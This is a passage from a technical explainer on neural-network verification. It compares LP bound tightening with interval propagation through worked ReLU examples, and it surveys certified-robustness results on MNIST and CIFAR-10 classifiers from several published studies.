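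The test that needs the least computation compares the ranges of the labels' scores. Tjeng and colleagues prove that, when computing the maximum of several values, one can drop any value whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound. If the true label's lower bound is at least as high as every other label's upper bound, no other label can score higher.

The ranges of two scores can overlap even when one score is always higher. Suppose the true label's score is h₁ + 1 and the rival's is h₁, with h₁ between 0 and 2. The ranges are 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, so comparing them can't rule out the rival. A linear program that maximises the rival's score minus the true label's returns −1, which proves that the rival's score is always lower. Bounding the difference directly is therefore better than bounding each score separately and comparing the ranges.

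If this test doesn't rule out a rival, the verifier can tighten the bounds under the condition that this rival wins. The resulting bounds are valid only for that rival, so Yang and colleagues return to the original bounds before starting on the next. Once they have ruled out a rival, though, they know its score never exceeds the true label's, and they add that inequality to the linear programs for the remaining rivals. They begin with the rivals that look easiest to exclude, so that the linear programs for the hardest ones include the most added inequalities.

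They also found that the linear program can use a stricter condition, requiring the true label and a rival to have equal scores. This leaves fewer points to exclude than the inequality does. The network's scores change continuously with the input, so on a straight path from the correctly classified image to a misclassified one, the true label must tie with a rival somewhere. The path stays inside the box, so if no tie is possible there, the box contains no counterexample.

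With these additions, DeepSRGR proved 35 of 50 MNIST images robust on a network with three layers of 100 neurons, while DeepPoly alone proved 14. The comparison has no version that solves linear programs without the unsafe condition, so it does not separate the effect of the condition from the effect of using an LP solver.

Sometimes a verifier can rule out several alternatives together. In the scheduling queries, the property fails if any of the dishonest user's waiting tasks gets the highest score. Decima uses the same small network to compute every score from a list of numbers describing each task. Wu and colleagues replace the tasks with one imaginary task whose numbers range over a box that contains all of theirs. If the verifier proves that this imaginary task can never get the highest score, then none of the real tasks can. If the proof fails, they remove one task, check it separately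 and try again with a smaller box around the rest. On 66 queries with at least four such tasks each, this method settled as many queries as checking the tasks one by one, in about half the time (both versions could fall back on a MILP solver). An ordinary classifier does not allow quite the same shortcut, because each label has its own weights in the last layer.

### Fixing ReLUs until none is unstable

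A verifier can also use the unsafe condition to determine whether individual ReLUs are on or off. Strong and colleagues describe a preprocessing pass in Marabou that computes bounds on both the input and the output of each ReLU, whereas MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, bounds only the input.

In ordinary front-to-back tightening, separate bounds on a ReLU's output add nothing because they follow from the bounds on its input, but they can matter once the program also contains the unsafe condition. In the earlier query h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5, the lower bound on a₁ is −0.5 after the first pass, so the first ReLU still counts as unstable. But h₂ is at most 2, so h₁ must be at least 0.5. A real ReLU has a positive output only when it is on, so this one must be on in every counterexample. By the same argument, the second ReLU must also be on. Then h₁ + h₂ = a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the query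 is infeasible. This time the verifier did not need to redraw any triangles.

Bounding the outputs is also useful in Marabou because the relaxation that Strong and colleagues describe keeps the two lower sides of the triangle but not the upper one. The ReLU's own upper bound is then the main limit on how large its output can be.

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes *iterative propagation*, which reaches the same kind of conclusion by trial. The verifier temporarily assumes, for example, that a ReLU is off, and tries to solve the query within a short time limit. If the solver proves that this version has no solution, the ReLU must be on. In the example, assuming that the first ReLU is off makes h₁ = 0, so h₂ would have to be at least 2.5, which is impossible. The trials are independent, so many can run at once. The method is a borderline case of "without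 search", because the solver may split cases during a trial.

Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that the current version of the verifier offers LP tightening, forward-backward analysis and iterative propagation as options. Before any of these, its preprocessor repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints of a query, including those from the property as well as the network. Even this step, which takes little compute, can therefore propagate bounds backward from the output.

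If every ReLU becomes stable, no triangle relaxations remain, and a query with one rival label is an ordinary linear program. If the program has no solution, the query is still infeasible, but because the program is now exact, any solution is also a real counterexample.

Both outcomes occur when the example's input set is smaller, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic shows that a₁ and a₂ are both at least 0.25, so both first-layer ReLUs are on and h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ exactly. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum cannot reach 2.5. The linear program proves that the sum can reach 1.8 by returning an input with x₁ of at least 0.9.

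If a ReLU is stable only because of the unsafe condition, some allowed inputs may still turn it off. The linear program must therefore include x ≥ 0 as well as replace the ReLU with y = x. Without x ≥ 0, an "infeasible" result would still be valid, but a solution might have a negative x and therefore a negative y, which no ReLU can output.

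## How much tighter are the bounds than those of interval propagation?

LP bounds are never looser than interval bounds for the same network and input set. On the small networks measured so far, they are often about half as wide, and in the last layers of a deep network they can be a hundredth as wide. The number of stable ReLUs sometimes rises far less than the widths fall.

### Why LP bounds are never looser

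Interval propagation and the full linear program both bound a neuron in layer k from above by maximising w·yₖ₋₁ + b, but over different sets. Interval propagation solves the small linear program that Grimstad and Andersson describe, in which each output of layer k − 1 can take any value in its own range. Proving that the full program's bound is at least as tight therefore only requires showing that every point it allows also lies within those ranges.

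It goes layer by layer. In the first layer, LP bounds match the interval bounds if the input set is a box and can only be tighter if it is a smaller set inside that box. Now suppose that the LP bounds of layer k − 1 lie inside the interval bounds, and take any feasible point of the linear program for a neuron in layer k:

- This program contains every constraint of the programs for layer k − 1, so each pre-activation value x in that layer lies between its LP bounds l and u.
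- If the ReLU is unstable, the triangle requires y ≥ 0. Its upper line never rises above u, because x ≤ u. So y lies between 0 and u.
- If the ReLU is stably on, y = x, which lies between l and u. If it is stably off, y = 0.

In every case y lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), which is within the range that interval propagation uses. The linear program therefore optimises over a subset of the points that interval propagation allows, so its maximum cannot be higher and its minimum cannot be lower. The same argument then applies to the next layer. It also applies to a verifier that draws all its triangles from interval bounds and solves a linear program only for the output.

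The step for unstable ReLUs relies on y ≥ 0, so a method that drops this side of the triangle is no longer guaranteed to give bounds at least as tight as those of interval propagation. When DeepPoly keeps only y ≥ x as the lower constraint for a neuron whose input is between −2 and 3, it allows an output of −2, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.

### Two copies of one ReLU

Interval propagation ignores the inputs that a layer's neurons share. The smallest example subtracts a ReLU from an exact copy of itself:

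z = max(x, 0) − max(x, 0)

The true value of z is always 0. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1. Each copy outputs between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives z an upper bound of 1, with the first copy at 1 and the second at 0. The linear program uses the same x for both copies. The triangle limits the first copy to at most (x + 1)/2 and the second to at least 0 and at least x, so z is at most 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.

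If x lies between 0 and 1 instead, both ReLUs are stably on. The linear program sets both outputs equal to x and gets z = 0, which is exact, but the interval bound is still 1.

| Range of x | Interval upper bound | LP upper bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The LP's error comes only from unstable ReLUs, because their triangle relaxations are its only approximation. Interval propagation also introduces error at ReLUs that are stably on, where the network is linear.

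The gain depends on where zero falls in the input range. For any l < 0 < u, the interval bound on z is u, and the LP bound is the height of the triangle at x = 0, which is −l·u/(u − l). With l = −0.1 and u = 1, the LP bound is about 9% of the interval bound. With l = −1 and u = 0.1, it is about 91%. In this example, the LP helps most when a ReLU's input range is mostly positive and hardly at all when it is mostly negative.

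### How the errors grow with depth

Now multiply z by 4, feed the result into another pair of identical ReLUs, subtract them again, and repeat. The true value is 0 after every pair, but the bounds drift away from it if x starts between −1 and 1:

| Pairs of ReLUs | Interval upper bound | LP upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 |

After the first pair, the LP range of z is −0.5 to 0.5, so the next pair's input seems to range from −2 to 2. The triangle relaxation over that range has a height of 1 at zero, which is the next LP error. Each pair doubles the LP error and quadruples the interval error. With a factor of 2 instead of 4, the LP error would stay at 0.5 and the interval error would double with each pair. If x starts between 0 and 1, the LP bounds are exact at every depth, while the interval bounds are the same as in the table.

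Interval propagation through a layer with weights W turns half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| replaces each weight by its absolute value (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*). Suppose two layers have weights W₁ and W₂ and every ReLU between them is on. Over a box with half-widths r, the true output half-widths are |W₂W₁|r, but interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. This can be wider because positive and negative contributions that cancel in W₂W₁ no longer cancel when each weight is replaced by its absolute value. Interval propagation misses more of these cancellations with each further layer.

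LP errors grow with depth because a range that is too wide makes the next triangle relaxation too large. Such a range can also make a ReLU count as unstable when no allowed input switches it. In a trained network with ten hidden layers, Plate and colleagues found that the upper bounds grew exponentially with depth under both interval propagation and LP tightening, but the LP bounds were about two orders of magnitude smaller in the last layer.

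### When the two methods agree

LP bounds lie between the true range and the interval bounds, so they are exact whenever the interval bounds are. Interval bounds are exact in the first layer when the input region is a box. In a later layer, they are exact when a single input puts every neuron of the previous layer at the end of its range that the bound assumes. For example, if all the weights in a network are positive, the input with every pixel at its upper limit maximises every neuron at once, and the interval bounds are exact in every layer.

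Some mixed signs work too, as with b₂ = h₁ − h₂ in the earlier worked example.

Shrinking the input set also narrows the gap between the two methods' bounds, but only in absolute terms. Interval bounds change continuously with the input set and become exact when it is a single point, as Baader and colleagues note. If x in the two-copies example lies within 0.01 of 0.5, the interval bound on z is 0.02 and the LP bound is 0. An error of 0.02 may be harmless near the output, but earlier in the network, the weights of the many layers that follow can magnify it.

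### Functions that each method can bound exactly

Baader and colleagues study whether choosing a better network for the same function can avoid the looseness. They ask which piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network with a precise analysis, meaning that the bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every input box.

For functions of one input, interval propagation can handle every function that only rises or only falls. It cannot handle |x|, whichever network computes it. The triangle relaxation can handle all of these rising or falling functions and every convex function as well, including |x|. Take the network

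|x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)

with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The two upper lines of the triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, and they add up to exactly 1, the true maximum.

The toy network of Bunel and colleagues computes −|v₁ + v₂|, and the property to prove was that its output exceeds −5. The same calculation gives an LP lower bound of −4, which proves the property, while interval bounds could not.

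With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a function as simple as the maximum. Write it as

max(p, q) = q + max(p − q, 0)

with p and q between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 1, the LP bound is 1.5 (at p = q = 1, where the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5) and the interval bound is 2. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. They zoom in on a point of the line p = q around which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on that line. There they can reduce the whole network to a single ReLU without loosening its triangle bounds, and that leaves the network above, with its error of 0.5. The failure is surprising, because the maximum never falls when p or q rises, so its largest value on any box is just its value at the upper corner.

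Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place points with alternating labels at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line. A network is robust if the label stays the same within a distance α of each point. Networks with one hidden layer can be robust, but interval propagation cannot prove it for any of them once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), or nine points for α = 0.5. To alternate between labels, the network has to combine rising and falling pieces. Their slopes partly cancel in the real output, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values.

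Mirman and colleagues prove a weaker limit for deeper networks. For any ReLU network that classifies three points on a line, there is some valid robustness specification that interval propagation cannot verify.

These theorems are about exact bounds. If a small error is acceptable, interval bounds can be enough: Baader and two colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are accurate to within ε. Ordinary training won't necessarily find such a network, so how loose the bounds are in practice has to be measured.

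### Measured widths

Grimstad and Andersson compared several procedures, including interval arithmetic (LRR), LP tightening (RR) and MILP tightening over the earlier layers (LR). They averaged the bound width, u − l, within each layer and combined the averages into one number per network. On ten random networks with three inputs between −1 and 1 and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons, this number was 3.66 for interval arithmetic, 1.94 for LP tightening and 1.26 for MILP tightening. Compared with interval arithmetic, LP tightening therefore achieved about 72% of the reduction in width that MILP tightening did.

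They also measured trained networks. Some approximated random quadratic functions, and others modelled oil wells or risers, the pipes that carry oil from the seabed to a platform:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Interval width | LP width | LP as share of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 20, 10 | 5.83 | 2.92 | 50% |
| Quadratic | 4 | 50, 20 | 14.76 | 6.53 | 44% |
| Quadratic | 6 | 80, 40, 40 | 48.18 | 13.41 | 28% |
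| Well | 1 | 20, 20 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 92% |
| Well | 1 | four of 10 | 0.572 | 0.546 | 95% |
| Riser | 4 | 50, 50 | 2.92 | 2.00 | 69% |
| Riser | 4 | five of 20 | 13.42 | 4.12 | 31% |

The two riser networks show the effect of depth most clearly, because both have 100 ReLUs and model the same pipes with similar accuracy. The LP's advantage is much larger in the deeper one. But depth alone does not guarantee a large advantage. In the well networks, even the tightest procedure narrowed the interval bounds by only 8% and 5%, so there was little room for improvement.

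Some of the gain on the trained networks may come from limits on the output. The RR procedure includes the later layers and any output limits in each linear program, while LR leaves them out. On the quadratic networks with one input, RR even gave narrower bounds than LR. In the test on random networks, the output limits were too wide to matter, but the LP bounds were still only 53% as wide as the interval bounds.

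The gap is far larger on image classifiers. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) used 85 queries from a benchmark of the verification competition. The networks classify MNIST digits and have three, five or seven layers, with 256 neurons per hidden layer. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that uses gradient descent to tighten its linear bounds.

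| Method | Average width | Stable ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2,028 | 122 | 634 |
| CROWN | 96 | 454 | 302 |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 487 | 269 |
| MILP tightening, 30 seconds per problem | 13 | 654 | 102 |

(The total of about 756 ReLUs per query suggests that the counts leave out the first hidden layer, where interval bounds are already exact.)

The comparison does not include LP tightening, but Zhao and colleagues point out that α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds than LP tightening. The average LP width should therefore be at most 54, which is at least about 38 times narrower than the interval width. It is probably above 13, since MILP tightening uses the exact ReLUs. The reduction is much larger than the factor of two to four on most of Grimstad and Andersson's networks. The layers here are wider and some of the networks are deeper, and a few very loose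 layers can dominate the average.

Zhao and colleagues also solved a linear program for each query's final output, using each method's bounds to build the triangle relaxations. A result of at least 0 would prove the property. The average was −25,232 with interval bounds, −578 with α-CROWN bounds and −0.64 with MILP bounds. A verifier that keeps interval bounds for the hidden layers and solves a linear program only at the output therefore misses most of the possible improvement.

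One experiment, on a single query, varied how many earlier layers each MILP problem included. With two layers of weights per problem, the method stabilised no ReLUs in the third and fourth hidden layers, but with three it stabilised almost as many as with the whole network. The problems encoded every ReLU exactly, so the bounds were loose only because the links to earlier layers were left out.

In the newest and largest measurement, Plate and colleagues (2025) tightened the bounds of 1,080 networks with two inputs and one to ten hidden layers, trained to imitate three standard test functions. The LP bounds were on average 0.54 times as wide as the interval bounds (geometric mean). Two thirds of these networks use a clipped ReLU, which caps each neuron's output at 2 or 5. The cap already stops interval bounds from growing with depth, and in the clipped example that Plate and colleagues plot,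 the LP noticeably tightened the bounds of only the first few layers. The LP therefore probably tightens the bounds of ordinary ReLU networks by more than this average.

Their study also shows that the average interval width depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant does not change the network's function. Plate and colleagues chose these constants to cut the average width to 0.39 of its original value, without solving a linear program for any neuron. The output bounds and the number of stable ReLUs stayed the same. Average widths are therefore useful for comparing two methods on one network, but not for comparing different networks.

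### Stable ReLUs

Tightening the bounds on a ReLU's input stabilises it only if one of them crosses zero. On Grimstad and Andersson's quadratic networks with six inputs, LP tightening cut the widths by 72%, but the share of neurons it proved always off stayed at 3.4%. Grimstad and Andersson did not count neurons that are always on. Across Plate and colleagues' networks, the share of stable ReLUs rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points. But on the MNIST queries, α-CROWN raised the share from 16% to 64%, and LP tightening should stabilise at least as many.

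The difference probably comes from the size of the input sets. Grimstad and Andersson's quadratic networks and Plate and colleagues' networks had to be bounded over their whole input domain, where most ReLUs switch on and off. Even the procedure with the tightest bounds proved only 4.2% of the neurons in the six-input networks always off. An MNIST query covers only a small box around one image. MILP tightening proved 86% of the counted ReLUs stable there, so most of the ReLUs that interval propagation left unstable never switch inside the box, and tighter bounds can show this.

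## What share of queries is settled before search begins?

The share ranges from nearly all queries to almost none. Tjeng and colleagues found that over 95% of queries on one MNIST classifier needed no branching. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues solved linear programs for every neuron of another MNIST classifier and proved only 2% of the test images robust. Much of the difference arises because the first network was trained to have tight bounds and the second only to predict correct labels.

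### What the figures count

The two percentages also measure different things. Tjeng and colleagues counted *nodes*, which are subproblems in a MILP solver's search tree. Zero nodes means the solver finished without branching on any on/off variable. The count of zero-node queries overstates what tightened bounds can prove, because it includes queries for which the solver found a counterexample and queries it settled with the help of other steps it takes before branching, such as adding inequalities that cut away parts of the triangle relaxation.

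Tjeng and colleagues also counted the labels that the bounds eliminate. A verifier that rules out eight of nine rivals on every image settles 89% of the rival-label queries but proves no image robust. Their test compares the labels' score ranges, so it misses rivals that a bound on the score difference would rule out. It also eliminates any label that scores below some other label, which may not be the true one.

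Salman and colleagues' 2% is a *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a verifier proves robust. The denominator is usually the whole test set, including images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation and images with a real counterexample nearby. No sound verifier can certify either kind, so certified accuracy can be low even when almost every query is settled.

### Queries that needed no branching

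Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier, which uses the MILP solver Gurobi, on eleven combinations of network and ε, with three kinds of training:

- *LP training*, a method of Wong and Kolter, uses the dual of a linear program to compute an upper bound on the loss that any perturbed image could cause, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound.
- *SDP training* does the same with a semidefinite relaxation, another type of convex relaxation.
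- *Adversarial training* uses no bounds. It trains on misleading images found by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the loss.

| Training | Network | ε | Median nodes | 90th percentile | Labels eliminated (mean) | Unstable ReLUs (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | Large convolutional | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.87 | 312 |
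| LP | Small convolutional | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 6.57 | 121 |
| Adversarial | Two layers of 200 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 4.77 | 55 |
| Adversarial | Small convolutional | 0.1 | 0 | 201 | 3.14 | 546 |
| SDP | One layer of 500 | 0.1 | 39 | 17,608 | 0.00 | 298 |
| LP | Small convolutional | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 5.84 | 116 |
| LP | Small convolutional | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 4.57 | 151 |
| LP | Large convolutional | 0.3 | 0 | 607 | 5.43 | 576 |
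| LP | Small convolutional | 0.4 | 1 | 79 | 2.67 | 173 |
| LP | Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0 | 1 | 7.06 | 371 |
| LP | Residual, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0 | 1 | 6.94 | 1,906 |

(CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other rows are for MNIST.)

The median number of nodes was zero in nine of the eleven settings, so at least half of the queries in those settings needed no branching. The remaining queries could require much more search. On the large LP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the solver needed at most one node for 99% of images but 20,784 nodes for the hardest image.

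For the small LP-trained network at ε = 0.1, most of the zero-node queries were infeasible, meaning that the solver proved the image robust. More than 95% of the queries took zero nodes, and only 4.38% of the test images had a counterexample. Even if the solver found all of those counterexamples without branching, it must have proved over 90% of all the images robust at zero nodes.

The residual network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed test images, and at least 77% of all test images have a counterexample within the box. If the node counts cover the whole test set, most of this network's zero-node queries were satisfiable, so the median of zero nodes is little evidence of how strong the bounds are.

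The label counts show that Gurobi often finished without branching even when the ranges had not eliminated every rival label. On the small LP-trained network at ε = 0.1, it proved at least 90% of images robust at zero nodes. If the ranges had eliminated at least eight rivals on each of these images, the mean number eliminated across all images would have been at least 7.2, but it was 6.57.

The tightening clearly contributed. When Tjeng and colleagues computed this network's bounds over all legal images instead of the ε-box, the median node count rose from zero to 65. However, node counts do not distinguish queries that needed LP bounds from those that interval bounds alone would have settled.

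### What linear programs alone can prove

Salman and colleagues' verifier, LP-ALL, proves robustness without a MILP solver. It applies LP tightening to every hidden neuron, then solves one more linear program for each of the nine rival labels, minimising the true label's score minus the rival's. If all nine minima are positive, the image is robust.

For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, bounding the hidden neurons and checking the output takes up to 409 linear programs per image, or about four million for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Salman and colleagues' experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

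They compared LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY, a faster algorithm by Wong and Kolter that sets the dual variables by a simple rule instead of optimising them. They also ran the PGD attack and Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, with a limit of one hour per solve. The table below shows percentages of the test set, calculated from their upper and lower bounds on each network's error. All rows are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

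| Training | ε | PGD finds a counterexample | LP-GREEDY proves robust | LP-ALL proves robust | Open after PGD and LP-ALL | MILP proves robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.1 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 16.4 | 86.5 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 51.3 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 53.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 44.6 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 5.9 | 94.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.1 | 66.9 | 76.7 | 17.2 | 88.6 |
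| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 45.7 | 65.6 |
| LP | 0.1 | 13.4 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 3.9 | 85.6 |
| LP | 0.2 | 33.9 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 63.7 |
| LP | 0.3 | 57.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 2.9 | 40.2 |
| LP | 0.4 | 81.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 16.8 |

On the LP-trained networks, an attack and a set of linear programs settled at least 96% of images without any case splitting. The MILP solver finished every query on these networks, so the exact number of robust images is known. LP-ALL proved 97% to 99% of those images robust.

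The last row shows that certified accuracy can be a misleading measure of how many queries are settled. LP-ALL certified only 16% of the images but left less than 2% undecided. Certified accuracy was low mainly because the network misclassified 68% of the unperturbed images.

On the other networks, the linear programs left far more queries undecided, especially at larger ε. For the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, they proved about 2% of images robust. The MILP solver proved 6% within its time limit, and the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 47%.

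LP-ALL proved between 1 and 10 percentage points more images robust than LP-GREEDY. Some of this gain comes from solving the final linear program exactly, rather than from tightening the hidden neurons' bounds. For example, in an adversarially trained network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for that layer, so tightening cannot improve them. LP-ALL still certified 39.9% of images at ε = 0.1, against 32.5% for LP-GREEDY.

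That network appears to be the SDP-trained one in Tjeng and colleagues' table, because its test error, PGD result and MILP results match to the last digit, although the two papers describe its training differently. If it is the same network, comparing score ranges eliminated no labels, while linear programs on the score differences ruled out all nine rival labels for 40% of the images. That 40% is consistent with the median of 39 nodes, which means that fewer than half of the queries closed without branching.

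### The convex relaxation barrier

Many verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual method, replace each layer's activation functions with a convex region and then bound the output over the relaxed network. Salman and colleagues prove that none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the *optimal layer-wise relaxation*, which uses the smallest convex region for each activation function and solves the relaxed problem exactly. For ReLU networks, that region is the triangle, and LP-ALL computes the optimum.

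Taking the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLUs, does not help either. This means replacing constraints with penalties and finding the penalties that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues show that this best bound equals the optimal layer-wise bound, and they call the shared limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

The limit matters less the closer LP-ALL comes to the exact answer. To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues used ten images per dataset and searched for the largest ε at which each method could prove robustness. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the nearest counterexample PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as far from the image as the largest ε LP-ALL could prove robust. The ratio was below 1.5 for LP-trained MNIST networks and between 1.5 and 2 for CIFAR-10 networks, regardless of training.

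If LP-ALL can prove robustness up to ε = 0.02 and PGD finds counterexamples only at 0.06 and above, only queries with ε between those values need search. The share that needs search therefore depends heavily on which ε the researchers choose. Because PGD can miss counterexamples, the correct answer to some queries in this interval is SAT.

A better algorithm of similar speed cannot remove the gap in general. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of robustness verifiers, cites a proof that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier can certify. This limit also applies to LP tightening, because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

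The barrier applies only to bounds that hold for every allowed input, so tightening under the unsafe condition can get past it, as in the earlier example with h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a tighter relaxation can also get past it while still treating neurons individually.

### Larger and deeper networks

LP-ALL's certified shares come from very small networks. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) tested networks with up to 88,500 neurons. They compared their own verifier, RefineZono, with DeepPoly and DeepZ, another symbolic method. RefineZono starts from DeepZ's bounds and tightens those of selected neurons. In most networks it uses MILPs in the early layers and linear programs in later layers, so its results don't measure LP tightening alone.

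The next table gives the percentage of images that each verifier proved robust. "Robust" training here means DiffAI, a method that also trains on computed bounds.

| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | Robust | 0.07 | 38 | 53 | 53 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | Normal | 0.02 | 31 | 47 | 67 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | Normal | 0.02 | 28 | 44 | 59 |
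| MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | Normal | 0.015 | 13 | 32 | 39 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | Normal | 0.015 | 12 | 30 | 38 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 0.12 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | Robust | 0.2 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Robust | 0.1 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 100 | Normal | 0.0012 | 31 | 46 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Robust | 0.03 | 17 | 21 | 21 |

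Singh and colleagues chose each ε so that complete verification was no longer feasible. This favours hard queries, so these shares are not typical. They also removed misclassified images, so the percentages can't be compared directly with certified accuracy over a whole test set.

Going from six to nine layers of 100 neurons lowered RefineZono's share from 67% to 59%, while the other two methods lost three points each. The deeper network may be less robust, which could explain some of that loss. Width had a larger effect than depth. With six layers of 200 neurons, every method proved fewer images than with six layers of 100, even though ε was smaller.

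The largest network had the highest share of queries settled before search, so size alone does not make a network hard to verify. Its training was designed for verification. It was also the only network on which RefineZono used linear programs without MILPs. The linear programs verified no more images than DeepZ had, but DeepZ had already verified 97%, which left little room for improvement.

Singh and colleagues also ran complete verifiers on a small network with three layers of 50 neurons. They chose ε = 0.03 because DeepZ proved fewer than 40% of the images robust at that perturbation size. The complete verifiers proved 85% robust. In that test, their implementation of the LP-based method called the MILP solver only if linear programs failed to prove the property, but the paper does not report how many images the linear programs settled.

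### Networks trained for interval bounds

Interval propagation can certify nearly every image by itself on some networks, although its bounds are usually loose. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal and colleagues (2018) used interval bounds during training. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole box. Training the network to reduce this bound makes it more robust and tightens its interval bounds.

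A small example shows how training can tighten the bounds without changing the function. For positive x, these two networks both compute y = x:

- Network A: y = max(2x, 0) − max(x, 0)
- Network B: y = max(x, 0)

Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the property to prove is y > 0.3. In network A, interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLU outputs by [0.8, 1.2] and [0.4, 0.6]. It therefore bounds y by [0.2, 0.8], which is too loose to prove the property. In network B, it bounds y by [0.4, 0.6], which proves the property. A linear program proves the property for both networks because every ReLU is stably on.

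A and B have the same outputs, so ordinary training doesn't favor either, but training on interval bounds favors B because A's wider range means a larger upper bound on the loss. Over many steps, training on interval bounds removes weights whose contributions cancel, which interval arithmetic handles badly.

In Li and colleagues' leaderboard, which covers results published up to August 2022, Gowal and colleagues' method has a certified accuracy of 97.77% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 91.95% at ε = 0.3. A later training method, also verified with interval bounds, reached 97.95% and 93.10%. For more than nine in ten images, a verifier could skip both linear programs and search on these networks. CIFAR-10 is much harder. At ε = 8/255, the best result with interval bounds was 34.97%, and the best deterministic result of any kind was 40.06%.

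Li and colleagues also benchmarked many verifiers on the same networks. They found that complete verifiers were the best choice for relatively small models. On larger models, complete verifiers were too slow and methods based on linear relaxations usually certified the most, although a wide gap remained between their results and the PGD results.

Networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines CROWN and interval bounds, were a special case because IBP and CROWN certified a high share of images while the other verifiers failed. LP bounds are never looser than interval bounds, so a verifier that solves linear programs can't have failed because its bounds were too loose, and it probably ran out of time.

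The advantage depends on matching the verifier to how the network was trained. Li and colleagues found that a mismatched verifier often certifies few images even on a robustly trained network. A high certified share under interval propagation therefore does little to predict how the method would perform on a network with ordinary training.

### Why fewer unstable ReLUs do not always mean more proofs

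Unstable ReLUs are the only source of error in the triangle relaxation, but their number seems to explain only part of the variation in how many queries the linear programs settle. Tjeng and colleagues trained a separate small convolutional network on MNIST for each ε. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, the mean number of unstable ReLUs rose only from 121 to 173, out of 4,804, while the mean number of labels eliminated fell from 6.57 to 2.67.

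The likely reason is that a proof depends on the margin between the true label and the other labels as well as on the error in the bounds. A bound that is off by 3 points still proves the property if the true label leads by 5 throughout the box, but not if it leads by 1. The network for ε = 0.4 misclassified 26% of unperturbed images, against 2% for the one for ε = 0.1, so it probably had narrower margins on many of the images it classified correctly.

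For a fixed network, a larger ε makes queries harder to settle before search. It widens the bounds, which makes more ReLUs unstable, and it lets the input move closer to a rival label. On the small network LP-trained for ε = 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. Two other networks, trained differently, showed no such jump.

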